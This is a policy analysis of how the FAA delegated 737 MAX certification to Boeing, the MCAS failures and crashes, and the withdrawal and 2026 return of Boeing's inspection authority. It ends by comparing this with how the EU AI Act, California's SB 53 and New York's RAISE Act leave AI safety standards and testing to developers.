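The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger, more efficient engines, which changed how it handled. In steep turns at high speed, the controls could become too light to meet the FAA's rules.

Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the aircraft's nose up or down. By pushing the nose down, MCAS made pilots pull harder on the controls, as the rules required. According to press reports that Raso cites, Boeing chose MCAS to avoid a redesign that would have required a slow new certification and expensive retraining for pilots.

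Boeing was determined to spare airlines that retraining. In June 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They warned in their minutes that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." A unit member agreed with the plan, and the House staff found no evidence that this person told the FAA about it.

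Boeing's description of MCAS as a modification of the older system had some basis, since both systems moved the stabiliser. But the inspector general found that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA because Boeing had presented it that way, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

The technical review team thought MCAS was new in an important way, because it used the stabiliser to change how the controls felt. If the FAA's specialists had fully understood this, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and a manufacturer work out how to handle an unusual feature. The team believed preparing the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

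Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a more powerful version of MCAS to fix this. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design. Christopher Hart, who chaired the technical review, described this as a change from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

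Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed. Its officials learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House staff couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### What the safety assessment missed

Boeing didn't update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to explain that MCAS now worked at low speed. The information it did provide was scattered across revised versions of documents for the previous 737. It sent the FAA only a summary of its hazard analysis, too late for the agency to influence the design. Many of the assumptions behind the analysis were in Boeing's internal files.

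One of those assumptions was that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. But a pilot who took ten seconds would let MCAS complete the full 2.5 degrees.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allowed one second to notice a problem and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no studies supporting these numbers. The three-second figure dated to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming. A NASA study found that airline pilots took much longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected something to go wrong.

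In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Four unit members knew about this, and staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Boeing's estimate of how often MCAS might fail was also generous. It had to show that a failure with hazardous effects would happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. Its analysis assumed that the aircraft would spend only a thousandth of its time in the conditions where the failure would be hazardous. The failure itself could then happen as often as

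(1/10,000,000) ÷ (1/1,000) = 1/10,000,

or once in 10,000 hours. The technical review team objected that this thousandth came from a method for choosing flight tests, and that using it to calculate the risk of a failure wasn't standard practice. It also says little about the danger of a faulty sensor during an ordinary climb, which is what the pilots in both crashes faced.

The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side, that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In 2015 a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In 2016 a unit member raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing didn't properly address those concerns, and the unit member didn't take them to the FAA.

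### What the FAA knew

Boeing employees did nearly all the analysis of MCAS. According to Raso, the two FAA employees who reviewed it were relatively unfamiliar with the complex systems involved.

The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew Boeing had expanded MCAS, but key certification engineers did not (The National, *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*). Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the change. The inspector general blamed poor communication within the FAA and between the agency and Boeing (Insurance Journal, 2020).

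Most of this was within the rules. The Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with adding new technology to old aircraft. The House staff found that in several cases unit members kept important safety information from the FAA because nothing required them to share it. A regulator that relies on a company's employees for such information should at least require them to report it.

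### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS started pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. This saved the aircraft, which landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut the power.

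The next morning a new crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to pull it back up. Thirteen minutes after takeoff, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, but it let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

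Boeing's safety case should have worked for an ordinary crew facing a faulty sensor and several alarms. Some people blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air did have maintenance problems, and the Ethiopian first officer had flown 737s for only 207 hours, but both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. An experienced pilot solved the problem on the flight to Jakarta, though he had the advantage of not also having to fly the aircraft.

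The FAA (2022) later listed three main safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. Members of the Boeing unit had raised concerns about the first two before the FAA approved the aircraft.

### Pressure on unit members

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its unit members, whom it then called authorized representatives. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

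These percentages cover only the people who answered, out of roughly 1,500 in the unit. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and people who feared retaliation less likely, so the true share could be higher or lower. Someone can also feel pressure without giving in to it. Still, when 29 percent of respondents are worried about reporting any pressure, a regulator shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that all is well.

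The FAA had signs of the problem too. Its office overseeing Boeing interviewed unit members and formally found undue pressure. An earlier FAA investigation had found that people at Boeing who should have represented the FAA's interests were representing the company's. In a settlement in December 2015, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its unit would not advocate for the company. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations, but that the FAA hadn't used its power to seek up to $24 million in additional penalties. Those penalties were a middle step on what Ayres and Braithwaite call an enforcement pyramid.

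In 2021, years after the 737 MAX was certified, the inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit still didn't make its members independent enough. An expert panel that Congress had required in its 2020 reform law began examining Boeing's safety culture in 2023. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews, reviewed seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents, and published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

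The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit's management had made it harder to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determined whom the company would furlough first. Unit members and other employees also doubted that Boeing's internal reporting systems would protect people who raised concerns.

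The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had a slogan, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The panel also warned that Boeing's safety programme might not last if employees got feedback late or not at all.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel's findings describe Boeing several years after the crashes, so they can't prove what unit members experienced in 2016, but they show how hard it is to make people independent of a company that sets their pay.

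### Missing expertise or opportunism

*Hazards of industry self-regulation*, a preprint about Boeing and the FAA, argues that the FAA failed only partly because it didn't understand the aircraft. On this view, the FAA designed its oversight to make up for its lack of expertise but paid too little attention to opportunism, the risk that Boeing would exploit what the FAA didn't know. Stricter FAA oversight is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself. The preprint proposes five principles for designing oversight that addresses both problems, in aviation and in other self-regulating industries.

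The FAA lacked expertise. Only six of the 24 engineers in its Boeing office were senior, and the office had two technical staff for each aircraft programme. The FAA also had very few certification staff who specialised in how people interact with machines. Such specialists might well have questioned the four-second assumption. Boeing took the numbers from the FAA's own guidance, so opportunism can't explain that mistake.

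Nobody needs rare expertise to see the danger in a system that can repeatedly push an aircraft's nose down based on one sensor, and Boeing's unit members saw it. The FAA mostly needed someone to tell its certification engineers how MCAS worked, what the redesign had changed and what had happened in the simulator.

The best evidence of opportunism is the 2013 meeting, because the employees wrote down their motive. They wanted to avoid extra certification work and training, and they chose a description of MCAS that would help them do so. This doesn't mean they thought MCAS was dangerous. In 2013 it was still the weaker version, and they may have considered the extra scrutiny a waste of time.

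Opportunism explains the later steps less well. The House staff concluded that Teal approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and he couldn't have been hiding a danger he didn't understand. Bamberger's account of how routines filter out unwelcome information fits them better. Each group could do its job without seeing the whole risk. One described MCAS as a small change, another made it more powerful, and a third revised documents that still described the old version.

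Pressure to save time and money probably made this worse. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark the programme's milestones. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the planned testing of the aircraft's electronics. In 2013 it rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed indicator because of the cost and because the change might have led to simulator training for pilots. None of these decisions caused the crashes on its own, and every large project has deadlines, but they show that a Boeing employee who was unsure about MCAS would have felt pressure to avoid delay and expense.

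### Capture and pressure from Congress

The House staff's preferred explanation, regulatory capture, has some support. FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 56 percent of those in the certification service thought that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Bahrami left the FAA for a trade group that advocated for Boeing, then returned as the agency's head of aviation safety.

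However, a captured regulator fails to act on what it knows, and before the first crash the key FAA officials didn't know how powerful MCAS had become. Capture better explains decisions the FAA made knowingly, such as continuing to delegate more to Boeing after the 2015 settlement. It may also help explain why the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, but officials could have honestly believed that pilots would cope now that they had instructions.

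The role of Congress is harder to judge. The 2012 law encouraged the FAA to rely more on industry around the time Boeing was designing MCAS. But it didn't force the FAA to hand over the safety documents for MCAS, and an FAA manager co-led the committee that recommended expanding ODA. Congress was more clearly responsible for the FAA's budget, and therefore for how many experienced engineers the agency could hire.

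FAA employees had warned about this. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, three unions criticised a plan that they said would cut FAA engineers' involvement in certification by 60 percent. They argued that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with a lot of money at stake to always make the right findings. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but they identified the right risk.

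### The record in delegation's favour

Supporters of delegation can point to decades of improving safety. In August 2018, two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA announced that the rate of passenger deaths in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Hart gave the certification process much of the credit for aviation's exemplary record, and his team noted that most aviation regulators worldwide delegate.

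This is good evidence that a country can delegate a lot of oversight and still have very safe airlines, but much weaker evidence for ODA. The US figures exclude both 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. Aircraft also fly for decades, so most of those safe flights were on designs regulators approved before Boeing received its ODA authorization in 2009.

Counting new aircraft designs is a better way to judge ODA than counting flights, but there were only a few designs. Regulators grounded two of them, the 787 in 2013 after battery fires and the 737 MAX. The House staff acknowledged that ODA wasn't responsible for everything that went wrong with either aircraft. With so few designs, even a perfect record would have been weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

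The good record may even have done some harm. The House staff thought it made both Boeing and the FAA complacent, so people came to treat following the rules as proof of safety. That fits Achim and Knoepfle's prediction that regulators relax their oversight of a firm that seems to be doing well.

### Which condition failed first

The checks independent of Boeing failed first. When Boeing received its authorization in 2009, its managers gained control over the people who checked its designs. The inspector general raised concerns about such arrangements in 2011, before Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX.

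It is harder to say when Boeing's goals and the FAA's diverged. Boeing never wanted a crash and had strong commercial reasons to prevent one. But it also wanted less scrutiny and less pilot training than the FAA might have required, and its employees were acting on those goals by June 2013.

By December 2015 at the latest, the FAA no longer had good reason to trust Boeing, because that month's settlement confirmed that Boeing's representatives had been putting the company first. Yet by November 2016, the month of Boeing's survey, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification tasks.

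The old system might not have prevented the disaster. The engineers who reported to the FAA were also on Boeing's payroll, and one of them might have agreed to play down MCAS too. But the FAA would have chosen that engineer, and its staff would have had more chances to ask what had changed.

The FAA could also have kept the review of MCAS's safety documents instead of delegating it to Boeing. The technical review team believed that if the agency had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have made the design safer. Reading the documents alone might not have been enough, because Boeing hadn't updated them. But the FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, so an FAA engineer who compared the documents with what the flight-test staff had seen could have noticed the mismatch.

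## How the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority and gave it back

After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA took back one of the jobs it had delegated to Boeing, which was issuing airworthiness certificates. Each certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, and Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without one.

| From | Who certified finished 737 MAXs | Who certified finished 787s |
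|---|---|---|
| Before November 2019 | Boeing | Boeing |
| 26 November 2019 | FAA | Boeing |
| 15 February 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | Both, in alternating weeks | Both, in alternating weeks |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

The withdrawal didn't address the cause of the crashes. MCAS was part of the design, which the FAA approves separately by issuing a type certificate. Even a perfect inspector would have passed the Lion Air aircraft at the factory, because Boeing had built it with the software the FAA had approved. The FAA never cancelled Boeing's wider ODA, and in 2025 renewed it for three years.

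The withdrawal for the 787 fitted the problem better. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), Boeing began finding unacceptable gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage in 2019. Its engineers allowed unfilled gaps of no more than 0.005 inches, about the thickness of two sheets of paper. The problems held up deliveries for almost two years in total.

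Boeing required its suppliers to inspect the first parts they made, to show that their production processes could meet the design. One supplier did not do this until its 534th fuselage section. Only one of the seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection, and it was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. This could be a coincidence, but the missing inspections were a warning that neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed. Boeing had a strong financial reason to look for defective parts, which led to losses of more than $5.8 billion.

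### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which limited the delegation of findings on critical design features. Boeing had chosen the members of its own ODA unit. The law also requires the FAA to approve each new member and prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with unit members' work.

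In September 2022 the FAA told companies with ODA units to report alleged interference. Boeing had been taking almost six months on average to report such allegations. After it revised its procedures in June 2023, it reported them within seven days but still left out details the FAA needed to judge whether Boeing had handled them properly.

The FAA was also slow to review allegations. When the inspector general examined 34 of them, the agency had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. Reviews that take this long do little to help a unit member whose manager wants an aircraft approved this week.

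### The first attempt to return the authority

In August 2023 FAA officials began the process of letting Boeing certify finished aircraft again. The official who drafted the request said the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. But in the official's own data on the 737, the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, or by almost three per aircraft in total. FAA inspectors may have become better at finding problems, but even then the data didn't show that quality had improved. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections.

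FAA managers thought unit members were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, because it is the last step before delivery. The managers who supported the request believed Boeing had dealt with that pressure. They didn't know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of it.

The agency also said it had criteria for returning the authority, but it couldn't produce them when the inspector general asked. Without criteria, neither Boeing nor the FAA could say what evidence would have justified returning the authority or refusing to.

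### The door panel

Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to replace damaged rivets. A photograph taken after they closed it showed no retaining bolts in three places where they should have been visible.

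Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when only the FAA could issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, so the FAA had certified this aircraft itself. Some news reports, including Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), give the impression that Boeing lost its authority because of this accident, which obscures the FAA's own approval of the aircraft. By the final inspection, the cabin lining had probably covered the place where the bolts were missing, so moving that inspection from Boeing to the FAA couldn't fix the problem.

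The FAA temporarily grounded similar aircraft, gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to improve quality, and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. Boeing's chief financial officer admitted that the company had for years "prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory" over doing the work properly. The cap worked against that habit because Boeing could no longer earn more by speeding up production.

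The production cap was also a much stronger penalty than a fine. Fortune (2025) reported that the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, less than the price of a single 737. In Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the cap belongs well above a fine but below closing the factory. The FAA could also relax the cap gradually, and raised it to 42 aircraft a month in 2025 and 47 in 2026.

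### The alternating weeks as a test

In late September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began certifying some of the finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. This addressed the problem that the FAA couldn't find out whether Boeing's unit members would resist pressure at the final inspection without letting them do the inspection.

While the test was running, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said at a conference in Singapore that Boeing still "needs to do more", Airways magazine reported. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that it would return the authority in full. Over eight months, it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when it issued the airworthiness certificates and the weeks when Boeing did.

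The announcement doesn't define "comparable" or give any figures, such as the number of aircraft inspected or problems found. On the most favourable interpretation, the aircraft were equally good in both sets of weeks and the two groups of inspectors were equally strict. Comparable findings could also mean that both groups missed the same defects, or that Boeing's inspectors saw worse aircraft but were more lenient. Boeing knew whose week it was, and could in principle have held back its most troublesome aircraft for its own weeks. Nothing suggests that it did, but assigning aircraft to inspectors at random would have ruled this out.

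The number of aircraft also limits what the test could show. Suppose Boeing and the FAA together certified 40 aircraft a month, or 160 each over eight months. If inspectors recorded an average of 10 problems per aircraft, with a standard deviation of 5, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.1 between the two averages. The test could therefore show whether Boeing's inspectors were recording noticeably fewer ordinary problems than the FAA's.

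Defects as serious as missing bolts are much rarer. If one aircraft in 500 had such a defect, there would be a 53 percent chance that none of the 320 aircraft had one. In that case, the two sides' findings would look the same even if Boeing's inspectors would have missed every such defect.

A better test would have had both sides inspect some of the same aircraft, much as Behn and colleagues compared German banks' estimates for the same borrower. It would also have let the FAA estimate how many defects both sides had missed. Suppose Boeing's inspectors find 40 defects and the FAA's inspectors, working separately, find 50, with 20 on both lists. The FAA's inspectors found half of Boeing's 40, so they probably found about half of all the defects, which puts the total at

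(40 × 50) ÷ 20 = 100.

Together the two groups found 70, so about 30 remain. This estimate is too low if some defects are hidden from everyone, as the missing bolts probably were.

### Being good while being watched

Boeing knew throughout the test that the FAA was comparing its results, and it badly wanted to pass, so its managers had a strong reason not to interfere with unit members. Now that Boeing has its authority back, that reason is weaker, while the pressure to deliver is growing. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Bedford had already said he expected the company to ask for further production increases. Achim and Knoepfle's work on trust also suggests that a firm in this position will relax.

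However, Boeing couldn't easily fake the quality of the aircraft. If FAA inspectors found few problems over eight months in the weeks when they did the inspections, the factory was probably working better, whatever Boeing's motives. The test was therefore better evidence that the factory had improved than that Boeing's inspectors would stay independent once nobody was comparing them with the FAA's.

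Unit members' independence also depends on how Boeing schedules inspections. Before 2019, Boeing could present an aircraft for inspection at any time, which could leave unit members too little time before the delivery date. When the FAA took over, it required Boeing to schedule inspections in advance. Keeping that rule would protect unit members more reliably than asking them to complain, but the July announcement doesn't mention it.

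### Moving inspectors earlier in production

The FAA's main argument for returning the authority is that its inspectors can use the time this frees to find problems earlier. The FAA (2025) promised that more inspectors would watch critical stages of assembly and check that mechanics were following the approved design. The door panel accident supports this argument, since an inspector in the factory might have noticed that bolts were missing before the cabin lining was installed.

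But the FAA inspected Boeing's factories poorly. Its rules required only 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, and it carried out more than 300, yet production problems persisted. According to the inspector general, inspectors often chose areas they already knew and rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays. They had no complete record of which of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes for the 737 and 787 had already been checked.

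They also treated most problems as isolated. Of 107 violations involving inspection and testing at the 737 factory, they classified only three as systemic. One problem they treated as isolated was a fault in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. The FAA's computer system couldn't easily show its inspectors when a violation had recurred after a fix, so they could miss this sign of misplaced trust.

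The FAA agreed to fix these weaknesses and set deadlines of September 2027 for improving its record systems and March 2028 for finishing the related training, but it returned Boeing's authority before either date. It had also promised "specific and measurable criteria" for the return by 30 September 2025, the day after the alternating weeks began. The FAA did not mention any such criteria in either of its announcements about Boeing's authority.

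The FAA could also end up using the time it hopes to save to cover staff shortages elsewhere. *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (Behm, 2026), testimony to Congress by the department's acting inspector general, reports that a third of the inspector positions at the FAA office overseeing United Airlines were vacant. That office doesn't oversee Boeing, but an agency with such gaps will be tempted to fill them with spare inspectors.

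Some critics doubted the FAA's judgment before the trial began. After the inspector general's 2024 report, Senator Tammy Duckworth, who then chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, accused the agency of trying to recreate the "permissive policies" that preceded the crashes (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*). Her criticism is fair to the 2023 request, which ignored the FAA's own data, but less fair to the 2026 decision, which at least followed a trial. Bedford told Shepardson that the aim was not to soften the requirements but to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process". The trial's results have not been published, so outsiders can't tell whether he is right.

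### Design approval since July 2026

The FAA has been more cautious about Boeing's designs. On 3 August 2026 it approved the 737 MAX 7, a shorter version of the aircraft, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots respond. It had left much of this work to Boeing on the original 737 MAX, so its closer involvement does more to prevent another design flaw like MCAS than any rule about final inspections.

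A software problem in the larger 737 MAX 10 soon tested the relationship again. On 26 September Boeing disclosed that the problem could stop pilots from using automated guidance in a particular landing situation. Two days later the FAA said it would not approve the aircraft until the problem was resolved, and Boeing's shares fell 6.9 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue* (2026). By 5 October the agency had cleared the issue because pilots remain in control when it occurs (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*).

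This is how disclosure should work, though the problem was fairly minor and Boeing had little to gain by hiding it. The fall in the share price also shows that being honest can cost a company money in the short run. The FAA limited that cost by resolving the matter within ten days, and it kept its right to delay approval.

### How to restore delegation

A regulator could follow a similar path with any firm that has lost its trust, but the FAA's experience suggests several improvements.

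1. **Set the conditions for return when withdrawing the authority.** They should address what went wrong and include evidence from the staff who investigate pressure on the firm's inspectors.
2. **Do the checks in-house and record the results.** The FAA's more than 900 inspections gave it a baseline, even though the official who wanted to return the authority misread it.
3. **Let the firm resume some of the work, and recheck a random sample.** The regulator should inspect the same items as the firm, and the firm shouldn't know in advance which ones. The results should be public.
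4. **Return the authority in stages.** Each product should qualify separately, especially if the regulator withdrew authority for different reasons, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX and the 787.
5. **Keep rechecking after the return.** This gives the firm a lasting reason to behave as it did during the test.

The FAA can catch common defects by rechecking a small share of Boeing's aircraft. If Boeing builds 47 737 MAXs a month and the FAA rechecks a tenth of them, it will inspect about 56 a year. If one aircraft in 20 has a defect that Boeing's inspectors missed and the FAA would catch, the FAA has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of them within a year. If the defect is on only one aircraft in 500, the chance is about 11 percent, so the FAA still needs people in the factory.

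The regulator should also decide in advance what would make it take the authority back. One missed paperwork error shouldn't be enough, but a serious defect that the firm's inspectors could have seen, or proof that a manager punished an inspector for refusing to sign, probably should. A return to alternating weeks would be a useful first response. Taking over every inspection again would strain the FAA's staff and could slow Boeing's deliveries, so officials might put it off until after another accident.

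## What AI law leaves to the developers themselves

The FAA could take back the job of issuing certificates from Boeing because that job legally belonged to the FAA, which had also written the rules that Boeing's aircraft had to meet. No government has certified frontier AI models. The companies that train them mostly write their own safety standards, run their own tests and judge the results. Recent laws require these companies to describe these practices, follow them and report serious accidents.

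### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act places extra duties on the developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

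*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the developer to evaluate its own model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The article sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Developers can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was drafted by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues. Under the Act, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European standard has to convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

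The Code works in four steps:

1. The developer writes a safety framework, which sorts risks into tiers and explains which ones it would accept.
2. It identifies the risks that a model could pose and tests for them.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria.
4. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The developer must complete this process before it puts a model on the market. It must also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, but the Code doesn't require the developer to wait for approval. At least once a year, the developer also reviews whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework.

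In aviation, the regulator sets the safety target. Boeing's estimate of how often MCAS might fail was optimistic, but Boeing couldn't change the target it had to meet. Under the Code, the developer proposes both the target and the estimate.

Outside evaluators are the main check during testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires a developer to have qualified, independent evaluators assess its model unless the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get deep access, including to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

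Both exceptions depend at first on the developer's own judgement. The developer decides whether its new model resembles an older, safer one, and it also searches for the evaluators. The second exception could matter a lot while few organisations can evaluate these models. Even when outsiders test a model, they don't decide whether to release it.

After release, developers have to report serious incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

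These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes. It can also demand access to a model, evaluate it independently and have it withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

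By the end of August, the AI Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to Zhang Ying's commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026). The requests asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models in use. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer's judgement, but only after finding out that it was wrong.

### State laws in the United States

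California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But the developer chooses the tests, the safeguards and the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. It must say how much it uses outside evaluators but doesn't have to use any.

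Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

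California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks the promises in its own framework, but can't sue just because those promises are weak. This gives developers a reason to promise little, and vaguely, although publishing a framework also exposes them to criticism from competitors, researchers and their own staff.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have disagreed with a developer about whether its model was safe enough. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates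 an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill.

Such penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly sales is tempted to skip a required test and has a 5 percent chance of being caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would be $75 million. In California, the expected penalty for one violation would be $50,000. A few days' lead over a competitor could easily be worth more than that. The larger financial threat in the United States is probably a lawsuit after an accident, which comes too late to prevent it.

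Zhang notes that developing a model, as well as releasing one, can bring a company under regulation in Illinois, and that yearly third-party audits will provide some indirect control over training. The main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

Congress could override the state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in June 2026. That month, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analysed an OpenAI proposal to replace the state laws with a federal one. Several federal proposals have followed, but they differ in how much state law they would preserve.

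### Testing by agreement

Government experts test some frontier models themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Developers also work with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in its first year concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. AISI argues that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise that others lack.

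These agreements give neither institute the legal power to stop a release. The developer decides what to do with the findings and can in principle stop cooperating. Khan notes that a White House executive order in June 2026 kept advance review voluntary.

The US government may have more influence in practice than the law gives it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, states in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the government already has something like a veto. But a developer can't design its tests to meet criteria it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are stopping the right models. The FAA had a similar problem in 2023, when it couldn't produce its criteria for returning Boeing's authority.

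| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | US and UK testing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who runs the tests | Developer, and outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Developer | Developer | Government institute, alongside the developer |
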